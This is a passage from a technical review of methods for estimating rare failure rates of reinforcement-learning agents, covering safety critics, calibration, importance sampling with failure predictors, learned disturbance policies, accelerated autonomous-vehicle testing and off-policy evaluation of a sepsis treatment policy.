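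The method distorts the probabilities further by giving less weight in training to failures that are further away and by taking the final score from the more pessimistic of five critics. These distortions matter little for the critic's purpose, which is to adjust the robot's actions when the predicted safety gets too low.

In tests with pushes on flat ground, the critic missed 8.0% of failures, compared with 16.8% for an earlier fall predictor, SafeFall. It also gave warning about 30 steps ahead, compared with SafeFall's 12, but it raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, compared with 1.6% for SafeFall. These rates warrant some caution because they imply an accuracy of at least 92%, while the paper reports 62%.

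Even if the rates are right, a high score is weak evidence of failure when the agent rarely fails. In a million episodes of an agent that fails once in 100,000, a critic with these error rates would flag about nine of the ten failures and about 74,000 safe episodes, so only about one alarm in 8,000 would be correct.

### Turning risk scores into probabilities

Many systems need only a ranking or a cut-off from their safety critics. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robot arms, sets its cut-offs using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The cut-off for predicted risk is 0.44 for plucking a block and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug, so a score of 0.5 is too risky in the first task but acceptable in the second. Moving the cut-offs by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9%, which suggests that the exact numbers matter little for this purpose.

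*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety critic to choose which terrain and disturbances a robot should practise on. Here too, the critic only has to identify the riskier conditions. With more weight on difficult terrain, 4.81% of episodes ended in failure, compared with 6.19% under the best competing method. On a real robot, lower-leg collisions fell by 63%.

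A tester who wants probabilities needs a calibrated critic, meaning that about 10% of states with a predicted risk of 10% should lead to failure. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses two common measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates across groups of predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1.

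Expected calibration error and the Brier score both depend on absolute error and barely penalize a critic for missing rare failures. If one episode in 100,000 fails, a critic that always predicts zero scores only 0.00001 on both.

The same paper recalibrates its scores by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score (the logarithm of the odds) by a constant. This can make overconfident predictions less extreme, but it can't correct for oversampled failures. Correcting for them in the example above requires subtracting about 12.9 from the raw score, whereas temperature scaling always leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged.

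Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with an observed failure rate, while ensuring that higher scores never get lower rates. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested it and related methods on camera-based control of two kinds of car and a cart that balances a pole. Recalibration consistently reduced overconfidence, even for predictions far into the future.

However, isotonic regression does not improve on counting failures for estimating p, because its fitted values always average to the observed failure rate. If the tester calibrates the critic's scores for the starting states of ordinary episodes, the average calibrated risk over those episodes is exactly the Monte Carlo estimate. If no episode fails, every calibrated risk is zero. The critic can still help show which starting states are riskier, provided it ranks them accurately.

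That ranking can also be wrong. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked agents that predict a whole distribution of future rewards. In 33 training runs on simplified Atari games, Prasad looked for states where the agent predicted a trade-off in risk between its two best actions, then restarted the simulator from those states and ran each action 2,000 times. The results refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predictions, depending on the algorithm and game, and confirmed almost none.

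For one algorithm, randomly shuffling the predictions between states would have led to about the same share of refutations, 81% compared with the actual 79%. The audit did work when the risks were real, confirming 96% to 100% of the known gambles in an artificial game. Recalibration and averaging several networks did not solve the problem. These agents predicted rewards in games, not failures, but the result is a good reason to check a safety critic's ranking against actual outcomes.

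Prasad's first audit copied the simulator's random number generator along with each saved state, so every run of an action from the same state had the same outcome. This gave the false result that none of the predicted risk was real.

### From frequent costs to rare failures

The standard benchmarks allow costly events far more often than a tester would expect from a reliable agent. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a robot can break its speed limit in 2.5% of steps. An agent that fails once in 100,000 such episodes fails in one step out of 100 million. Speeding is less serious than a crash, but at this limit the benchmark's critic is trained on costly events that occur 2.5 million times as often.

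The driving tests are closer to the problem of rare failures because they count crashes, but their lowest unsafe rate was still 14 in 2,000 (0.7%), which is 700 times 1 in 100,000. Violations were even more common in Wu and colleagues' test on a real advertising platform, which covered 204.8 million bidding records and required a minimum return for advertisers. CAL's violation rate there fell only slightly, from 18.2% in the third week to 17.3% in the fourth and final week.

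The measurements of bias also use too few episodes to detect rare failures. Wu and colleagues compared predictions with the results of 100 episodes, and Gao and colleagues used 1,000. An agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes would get through 1,000 without a failure 99% of the time. A critic that always predicted zero would then appear to have no bias, while one that predicted the true risk would appear slightly too pessimistic.

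This also affects the corrections. MICE adjusts the extra cost it adds using the costs in the current policy's episodes, and Liu and colleagues shift their critic's predictions to match recent measured costs. They describe this shift as a heuristic, not an unbiased estimate. If those episodes contain no failures, both adjustments push the predicted risk towards zero.

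## Simulator tests that pick hard starting conditions using past training data

A risk prediction too inaccurate to serve as an estimate can still help a tester choose which starting conditions to test. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on episodes from earlier, weaker versions of an agent and used it to pick starting conditions that looked dangerous. They then ran the final agent from those conditions and counted its failures.

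The off-policy data only affect which tests are run, because every failure counted in the estimate comes from the final agent. A poor predictor therefore slows testing but leaves the estimate right on average, as long as every starting condition that can lead to a failure could be selected.

### Learning from weaker agents

The network predicts the chance of failure from a given start,

f*(x) = P(failure | the episode starts from x),

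where x is the track or the initial pose. This chance can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the start alone doesn't determine the outcome.

The network learns from the training log because the final agent's own failures are too rare to learn from. For each logged episode, its inputs are the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much exploration noise the program had added. The data covers the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, which leaves out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often.

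They explain why old failures help with a simple model in which the risk is a product,

f*(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g measures how dangerous a start is compared with other starts, and h measures how prone version θ of the agent is to failure. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final agent's h is still hard to learn, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor. That changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the final estimate.

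### The estimation algorithm

Let f be the learned approximation of f*, and α a positive number that sets how strongly the tester favours risky starts. The algorithm is a form of the importance sampling described earlier:

1. Draw a start x in its ordinary proportions.
2. Keep it with probability f(x)^α. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the final agent from x. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total S.
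4. Repeat until the agent has completed n episodes.
5. Average f(x)^α over a very large number of ordinary starts, and call the result A. The estimate of p is A × S/n.

Only the third step requires running the agent, which takes far longer than evaluating the network. The importance weight of each failure is A/f(x)^α.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the best choice is α = 1/2, so that the tester picks each start in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If the start alone determined the outcome, f* would always be 0 or 1, and the square root would make no difference. It matters when some randomness is outside the tester's control. With a perfect predictor,

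relative variance = [M(α) × M(1 − α)/p² − 1]/n,

where M(α) is the average of f*(x)^α over ordinary starts. Setting α = 0 gives plain counting. If every start has some chance of failure, α = 1 gives exactly the same variance as α = 0, and the minimum lies halfway between them.

Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend. The car crashes once in 100 episodes on those tracks and once in 10,000 on the others, so each group accounts for about half of all crashes:

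| How the tester picks tracks | Share of tests on hairpin tracks | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proportions (α = 0) | 1% | 502,000 |
| Square root of the risk (α = 1/2) | 9% | 300,000 |
| In proportion to the risk (α = 1) | 50% | 502,000 |

With α = 1, the tester sees thousands of hairpin crashes but only about 25 on the other tracks, and those few determine the accuracy of the estimate. Using the square root gives a better balance between hairpin crashes and the others.

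The reduction is modest here because half the crashes happen on ordinary tracks. If the car crashed only on hairpin tracks, testing only those would cut the number of episodes needed from a million to about 10,000. Even then, 99 out of 100 tests would end safely, because choosing the track doesn't control what happens during the drive.

### Results for the two agents

The driving agent, trained on-policy, raced in the TORCS simulator, and the humanoid, trained off-policy, had to stay standing. To find a single failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks for the driver or 10,000 random poses for the humanoid, ran the agent on the track or from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They tested five agents in each domain.

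| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find one failure: random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to find one failure: predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate p within a factor of three: random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate p within a factor of three: predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows are for 95% confidence. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate p by a factor of about 14 for driving and 34 for the humanoid. This is a much smaller improvement than for the search, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

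Finding a humanoid fall took about 77 hours with random starts and 6 minutes with the predictor, or 76 minutes including the time to train it. For driving, the predictor cut the time 27-fold, including training.

The method worked after both on-policy and off-policy training, but this doesn't show which kind of training log is more useful, because the two agents also differed in their tasks, failure rates and the type of network that predicted their failures.

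In another test, the researchers tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Even after 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester would have had to choose among them at random. The version chosen using the predictor-guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one expected from random testing.

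Much longer tests, with 160,000 episodes per version, also showed that reliability did not improve steadily during training. The last version was not a safe choice, so an earlier agent is not always weaker than a later one.

### Rerunning old failures

A simpler method is to skip the predictor and rerun the starting conditions that led to failures in training. Uesato and colleagues tried this too, beginning with the failures that had occurred with the least exploration noise and, among those, the most recent. For the humanoid, this method found a fall after a median of about 10,000 episodes, roughly a tenth as many as random testing took. But for one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old starts caused a fall, and the researchers had to go back to random starts. The slowest search took about 220,000 episodes, more than the 180,000 of the slowest random search.

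Rerunning the starting conditions of old failures didn't help find crashes in the driving task. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the old starting conditions were possible under test conditions, and none caused a crash.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, reran old failures on three other agents: a car that parks, a walking humanoid and a car that drives along a track. They left out the first 30% of the training data. The reruns produced an average of 31 failures in parking, 13 in driving and 1 for the humanoid. They then trained new agents under easier conditions, such as a car park with no other cars, to make them more robust to their old failures. For these agents, reruns and random starts each produced 1 failure in parking and 1 for the humanoid. In driving,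 reruns produced 2 failures and random starts produced none.

A more direct comparison of old and final agents comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*. They reran thousands of logged starts on the same three tasks with the final agent, including starts from which an earlier version had succeeded. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
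|---|---|---|---|
| Starts rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, passed now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, failed now | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Chance of failing now after a logged failure | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Chance of failing now after a logged pass | 0.5% | 4.1% | 6.4% |

The results support using old failures as a guide. In parking, the final agent was about 90 times as likely to fail from a start with a logged failure, and in the humanoid and driving tasks about 10 times as likely. But rerunning only the old failures would have missed about 30% of the final agent's failures in parking, 57% for the humanoid and 44% in driving.

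Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each start only once with the final agent. Biagiola and Tonella note that the humanoid and driving simulators are not deterministic, so the same agent can pass from a given start once and fail from it the next time. For the humanoid, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, as we would expect if much of the difference were random. The parking results show a clearer improvement.

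These agents also failed far more often than the ones this method is meant for. Their final failure rates ranged from 1.4% to 12.8%, and the walking humanoid failed over 7,000 times as often as the standing humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well old failures predict the failures of an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes.

### When old and new agents fail differently

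The simple product model assumes that training reduces the risk from every start by the same factor, but training can also introduce new weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't sufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those from earlier in training.

In the hairpin example, suppose the old agents crashed only at hairpins, so the predictor puts the risk on all other tracks at one in a billion instead of the true 1 in 10,000. With α = 1/2, only 3% of tests would be on those other tracks, and 10,000 tests would have a 97% chance of including no crash there. In that case, the tester would see about 97 hairpin crashes and report about half the true value of p, with a small estimated error. If one crash occurred on another track, its weight would be about 33 and the estimate would be roughly 17 times too high. Estimates would still be right on average,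 although almost every one would be badly wrong.

The researchers say this may be less likely in practice because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which keeps starts in the tests that would otherwise be neglected. For the humanoid, they also used a network that compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log and predicts a higher risk when none of them is close. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not with familiar poses that the agent used to handle and no longer does.

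They also checked the estimates against random tests, using 5 million episodes per driving agent and the 20 million humanoid episodes mentioned earlier. The estimates were close to the test results, so the predictors had not missed a large share of the failures. If testers could run random tests this long for every agent, they wouldn't need the predictor.

The suggested fallback is to run random testing and predictor-guided testing side by side. If random testing finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the estimate from predictor-guided testing. Running both takes at most twice as much work as random testing alone.

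The fallback limits the amount of testing better than it limits the error. With 15,000 random episodes, a tester would expect only 0.14 humanoid falls, so they would almost always use the predictor-guided estimate. Random testing can correct the predictor only when failures are common enough to count directly.

The defensive sampling described earlier uses ordinary starts in half the tests. It would make better use of the random episodes, because no failure could have a weight above 2. It would still need about twice as many episodes as random testing to find a kind of failure that the predictor had missed.

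*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) examines the same assumption with a testing program that reuses its experience from testing earlier versions of a system. This program did better than one that started from scratch on four problems involving grid worlds and driving. The paper does not settle when this kind of transfer works.

### Later predictors and the move towards search

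Later work has mostly tried to find more failures, without estimating p. Biagiola and Tonella trained a network on the starts and outcomes in an agent's training log, as Uesato's group had done, but they didn't choose from a pool of random starts. Their tool, Indago, takes an existing start and changes it step by step to raise the predicted risk, for example by turning a car to face away from its parking space. It can begin with random starts or with old failures. The table shows the average number of failures among 100 proposed starts:

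| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest predicted risk in a random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Old failures, changed one step at a time (hill climbing) | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Old failures, combined and changed over many generations (genetic algorithm) | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The predictor was useful for search even though it missed most failures. At its usual cut-off in parking, it flagged only 17% of the failures in the test data, and only 24% of its failure predictions were correct. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025) reports a similar result for a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. This network ranked parking starts hardly better than Indago's network, but a search guided by it found 19.1 failures per run instead of 15.0.

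The number of failures can exaggerate how much a search has discovered. Xu and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that began with old driving failures and found that 33.0 of its 36.8 failures per run were exact repeats from the training log, so they count only new ones. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends Indago to reward starting conditions that differ from those it has already chosen. In parking, this reduced failures from 14.5 to 10 but increased the number of distinct kinds from 5 to 7. The number of kinds rose from 3 to 5.5 in driving and stayed at 1 for the humanoid.

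The predictor in *DreamTest* learns from every step in the training log, whereas earlier predictors learned only from each episode's start and outcome. It is a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, including the agent's actions. It generates several imagined episodes from a proposed start and combines their predicted failures into a score. With 50 tests of the final agent, the best search guided by these scores found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best results with other predictors were 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the humanoid difference could be due to chance.

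The model learns the agent's actions from the training log, so the imagined agent still behaves partly like an old one. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy's actions in future versions.

None of these searches estimates p. To weight a failure, a tester must know the probability that the search would choose its start, which is very hard to calculate after many rounds of changes to the start. Indago's failure criterion is also unsuitable for rare failures. For the humanoid and driving agents, it counts a start only if the agent fails in more than half of ten runs from it. A start from which the agent fails once in ten runs would not count, though it could account for much of a reliable agent's risk.

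A tester could still use the newer predictors to help with estimation by putting their scores into the algorithm that Uesato's group proposed. The scores in *DreamTest* are not real probabilities, because the training data contain extra copies of failures, but the algorithm doesn't require real probabilities. If every score is above zero, errors in the scores affect only how many episodes the tester needs.

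## Simulator tests that make the surroundings more dangerous

Besides choosing the starting conditions, a tester with a simulator can change the odds of events during the episode, such as a gust of wind or another driver's sudden lane change, while leaving the agent's policy unchanged.

The importance weight of an episode is the probability of its outside events in ordinary operation divided by their probability in the test. The agent's action probabilities are the same in ordinary operation and in the test, so they cancel. The tester therefore needs a model of how often each outside event ordinarily happens, but doesn't need to know how the agent chooses its actions.

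### Raising the rate of a known hazard

Suppose a walking robot meets a strong gust in one episode out of 1,000. The gust knocks it over one time in ten, and it never falls otherwise, so the failure probability p is 1 in 10,000. If the simulator produces a gust in half of all episodes, the robot falls in one episode out of 20, and each fall has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. An estimate with a 10% error then takes 1,900 episodes instead of a million.

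Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, combined this idea with temporal-difference learning. They consider events that don't depend on what the agent does and that happen with a small probability ε at each step. The tester must know ε and be able to replace it with a higher rate ε̂ in the simulator, but needs no other knowledge of the environment's probabilities. After each step, the program updates the value of the current state:

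V(s) ← V(s) + η × [w × (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)],

where η is the size of the update. The weight w is ε/ε̂ if the event happened and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not.

The program also learns which rate to use in each state. The rate ε̂ starts at 1/2 and moves towards the share of the state's value that comes from the rare event. When that value is a failure probability, this is the share of future failures that begin with the event happening now.

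This rule suits temporal-difference updates, in which a learned value stands in for the rest of the episode, but it works less well for weighting whole episodes. If the robot also fell in one of every 10,000 calm episodes, about half of all falls would follow a gust, so the rule would produce gusts half the time. The tester would then need about 500,000 episodes for a 10% error, as many as with plain counting. With gusts 3% of the time, the tester would need about 266,000. As in the hairpin example, the best gust rate depends on the square root of the risk.

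Frank and colleagues first tested their method on small random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The system entered the rare state with probability 0.001, and that state carried a very large reward. For every step of their own method, they gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 steps, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the rare event. Their method was still more accurate, and it did about as well as an older algorithm that controls every transition probability in the simulator.

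The second experiment evaluated a fixed policy for building a telecommunications network between ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and any failure cut the network in two. The program raised the failure rate to about one per link every 54 days, and its estimate settled quickly. The ordinary estimate was still noisy after 2,000 simulated decades, although it reached the same value in longer runs. Both experiments measured expected reward, which depended mostly on rare events, rather than the probability of failure.

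Frank and colleagues assume that the tester already knows which events matter. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) drops this assumption. Its method, off-environment reinforcement learning, trains the agent while also learning which simulator settings make the agent's updates least variable. In one task, a car had to climb a hill, and in 1% of episodes the landscape shifted and all penalties grew a thousandfold. The program learned to produce this event in about 80% of training episodes, and the agent learned to cope with it. With ordinary training, average performance hardly improved. *OFFER* uses this search to train a better policy, but the same kind of search can also be used for evaluation.

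### Learning a disturbance policy

Raising a fixed rate of disturbances is a crude test when the danger depends on timing. For example, a push is more dangerous for a robot that is already off balance. A disturbance policy chooses outside events based on the current state, and testers can train it with reinforcement learning.

Let m(d | s) be the ordinary probability of disturbance d in state s. As before, u(s) is the chance of failure from state s, and q(s, d) is the same chance after disturbance d. Corso and colleagues give the ideal disturbance policy as

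b(d | s) = m(d | s) × q(s, d)/u(s).

A disturbance that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as common. The weight for each step is m/b = u(s)/q(s, d). If the disturbance fully determines the next state, q(s, d) is simply u at that next state, and the weights along a failing episode multiply to

u(s₀)/u(s₁) × u(s₁)/u(s₂) × … × u(s_last)/1 = u(s₀).

All the intermediate terms cancel, so every failing episode has the same weight, the failure probability itself. This is the zero-variance proposal described earlier, built one step at a time. Constructing it requires knowing u, so practical methods have to learn the disturbance policy and the risk together.

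Corso and colleagues developed two algorithms for this. The first runs batches of episodes and makes the disturbances in the worst episodes more likely. It gradually tightens the definition of "worst" until only real failures count. The second learns q by temporal-difference learning from a replay buffer and then applies the formula.

They tested both on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random pushes disturb it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. Its failure probability was about 2.5 in 100,000 when the pushes came in five fixed sizes and 2.0 in 100,000 when they could take any size. Each method had 50,000 episodes, in which plain counting would expect about one failure. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, served as a baseline and used the same distribution of pushes in every state. The table shows the average relative error over ten repetitions,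 with different numbers of disturbance policies working together:

| Method | Five push sizes: one policy | Five push sizes: four policies | Any push size: one policy | Any push size: two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 99% | – | 103% | – |
| Cross-entropy method | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| First algorithm (batches of episodes) | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Second algorithm (replay buffer) | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |

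Counting failures would take 4 or 5 million episodes to reach a typical error of 10%. The researchers obtained the "true" probabilities by counting over 5 million episodes, which would contain only 100 to 130 failures. These reference values therefore have a typical error of about 10%, and the experiment can't show whether the best results were more accurate than that. In early trials, both algorithms failed when the tester had to control many disturbance variables at once.

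*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* describes a similar method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which updates its risk estimate and its disturbance policy after every step. Both converge to the correct answer when each state has its own table entry. In a grid world where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, APE's estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for counting failures.

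A larger version replaces the tables with learned functions. In one test, where a car turned left across another car's path, the true crash probability was 1.7 in a million. The program learned to make the other driver accelerate early on, which caused a crash in 75% of episodes. Its estimate of the crash probability settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas counting crashes in ordinary simulations would take 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

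The accuracy was less impressive than the speed. Over five runs, the estimates of the crash rate averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. A tester could tell from these results that the crash rate is a few in a million, but not whether one version of the car is twice as safe as another.

### The likeliest failure and the total probability

Adaptive stress testing also trains a disturbance policy by reinforcement learning, but aims to find the single most probable failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that the method is best known for testing a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, by searching for the most likely flight paths that end in a collision.

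The difference is in the reward. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the disturbances are errors in the driving software's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. The search is rewarded with the logarithm of each disturbance's probability and penalized if the episode ends without a failure, more heavily if the car never came close to one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough penalty, the most probable failing sequence gets the highest score.

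That sequence can show an engineer what to repair, but it gives little information about p. In the pendulum test with five push sizes, the most common disturbance is no push at all, with probability 0.37, so no sequence of 20 disturbances can be more probable than 0.37²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The most likely failing sequence accounts for less than one ten-thousandth of the failure probability, and the rest comes from a vast number of other failing sequences.

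The driving study also used DiFS, a method that learns to sample from the whole distribution of failures. It finds a more varied set of failures, which is necessary for estimating p.

### Missed failure modes

A failure mode is a group of similar failures, such as all the falls to the left. Disturbance policies often settle on one mode and neglect the others, because an early success in one direction leads them to try that direction more often.

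In the pendulum tests where pushes could take any size, the first algorithm with a single disturbance policy usually learned to topple the pendulum to one side only. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, but their standard deviation across ten repetitions was only 2 percentage points. Repeating the whole procedure as a check would therefore have given nearly the same wrong answer each time.

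The cross-entropy method failed more severely in the left-turn tests of APE. It produced crashes more often than APE did, yet its estimates were zero to the precision reported, even in an easier version in which 6.3% of ordinary episodes ended in a crash. The researchers suspect that the method explored too little and concentrated on only some failure modes. In the harder version, the estimate of zero scored better than APE on the researchers' combined measure of bias and spread, which is based on absolute error.

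Multiple importance sampling reduces the problem by training several disturbance policies. The tester runs each of them for a share of the episodes and calculates every weight relative to their average:

w(h) = P(h) / {[B₁(h) + … + B_M(h)]/M}.

A failure then gets an extreme weight only if it is unlikely under all M policies. Corso and colleagues assigned each episode to the policy most likely to have produced it and trained each policy only on the episodes assigned to it, so the policies specialised. With two policies, one learned to push left and the other right. The average error fell from 51% to 10%, and the estimates were 4% too low on average.

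In the second algorithm, both policies tried to cause both kinds of fall, which made training less stable. Corso and colleagues think the replay buffer probably interfered with this specialisation.

Adding policies does not guarantee that they will find different failures. Even with four policies, the cross-entropy method's estimates were 50% too low when there were five push sizes. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) addresses this by pushing the components of the proposal apart during training. The tester doesn't need to know how many failure modes there are. The method gave accurate and stable estimates on a set of engineering reliability problems with several failure modes.

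A search for individual failures can help to check a proposal, because the tester can calculate the importance weight of any failure the search finds, even one the proposal has never produced. A huge weight would reveal what *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls under-coverage, where failures that matter in ordinary operation are too rare in the test. This check can't detect a failure mode that both the search and the proposal have missed.

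### Automated vehicles in simulated traffic

Traffic is a much harder setting than a pendulum because many vehicles act at once and almost every moment is safe. Weighting every choice of every driver would bring back the lamp-post problem on a huge scale. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) summarises a method, first published in *Nature*, that learns only from the dangerous moments.

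The method deletes the safe steps from each recorded drive and joins the rest. If only 20 steps out of 10,000 are dangerous, the learner sees a 20-step episode, and information about a crash has to pass back through only those 20 steps. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a driver running a red light as an example of what stays in the training data. The method then trains a neural network to control the surrounding vehicles so that the estimated crash rate varies as little as possible.

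Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain the learning step using a simpler version based on tables. A stand-in model of the tested car gives a first estimate of the crash risk in each state, and a state counts as critical if that estimate is above zero. Training episodes start in critical states, chosen evenly, and the surrounding vehicles may then pick their manoeuvres at random. The program still learns the crash risk under normal driving, so the learning is off-policy with respect to the surrounding vehicles, although the tested car always follows its own policy.

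Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe how a recent version of the test alters the traffic:

1. For each surrounding vehicle, multiply the ordinary probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, and add up the results.
2. If every total is zero, let all the vehicles drive normally.
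3. Otherwise, select the vehicle with the highest total and make its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All the others continue to drive normally.
4. Multiply the episode's weight by the ratio for the selected vehicle's manoeuvre.

Every other ratio is exactly 1, so thousands of harmless choices add nothing to the variance. The selected vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres follow the same formula as the ideal disturbance policy, except that the crash probabilities come from a model of a human driver instead of the tested car.

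Feng and colleagues' method was about 2,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic in one simulation test, and about 100,000 times faster in another. *TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator that uses the method to decide when hazards arise, reports the same range of speed-ups. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on an urban track and a highway track. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so the other drivers could behave dangerously without putting anyone at risk.

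If the tested car can crash in situations that the stand-in model rates as safe, the traffic stays normal there and such crashes rarely appear in the test. Yang and colleagues warn that the estimated crash rate may then be too low. They use several stand-in models and adjust the balance between them as test results come in, which made testing more efficient in simulated overtaking. The concern is practical, since Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

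*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports an estimated crash rate for Autoware of 3 per 1,000 miles, based on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. That is roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, and the developers fixed it.

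### From the simulator to the road

At a rate of 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, a tester could check the accelerated estimate by simulating about 33,000 miles of ordinary traffic, which would contain 100 crashes. For a car as safe as a human driver, where the accelerated estimate is more useful, the same check would take 33 million miles.

Even a perfect match with brute force would confirm only the failure rate in the simulator. In the gust example, every weight uses the assumed gust rate of 1 in 1,000. If real gusts are five times as common, the true failure probability is five times the estimate, and running more episodes won't reveal the error. If wind measurements later show a different rate, the tester can easily correct the estimate by recalculating the weights of the old episodes, without running new ones.

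The event model for traffic has to describe how often people drive badly. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, each driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted the rates of different human errors until the mix of crashes resembled official statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. The adjustments partly account for this match. It also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

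Reweighting can't correct for events the model leaves out. In the Autoware tests, the researchers bypassed the car's perception system and gave its planning software the exact position of every object. The simulator therefore couldn't produce a crash caused by failing to see a pedestrian, and the estimated crash rate excludes such crashes. The researchers also bypassed perception when they drove a real car among virtual traffic on a test track. That test added real steering and braking, and the car had several kinds of virtual crash, as it did in the simulator. But the laps were meant to show that the procedure works with a physical vehicle, not to measure a crash rate.

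## Evaluating a new policy from another policy's records

Testers can run a new policy in a simulator as often as they like, but they have to trust the simulator. Doctors can't try an untested treatment policy on thousands of patients to see how many die. They have records of real outcomes, but those outcomes followed from other people's decisions rather than from the new policy. Researchers have studied this problem at length using the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection that damages organs.

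### A treatment policy learned from hospital records

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital to develop a policy called the AI Clinician. Every four hours, it chooses doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each treatment has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions.

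The researchers grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and counted how often each action led from one state to another. From these counts they built a model of how patients respond to treatment, and used it to calculate which actions had the highest expected reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They left out treatments that doctors had rarely used.

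Researchers estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy by reweighting the histories of patients whom doctors had treated, using a form of the weighted importance sampling described earlier. In a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

These values include a discount of 1% per four-hour step, so they don't translate directly into survival rates. If a typical record has 13 steps, a value of 56.9 means about 18% of patients die, which is close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. A value of 84.5 means only about 2% die. It is hard to believe that changing the doses of two treatments would save so many lives.

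### The few patients who determine the estimate

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how such estimates can go wrong. It examines a policy similar to the AI Clinician's, trained on data from patients in the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors.

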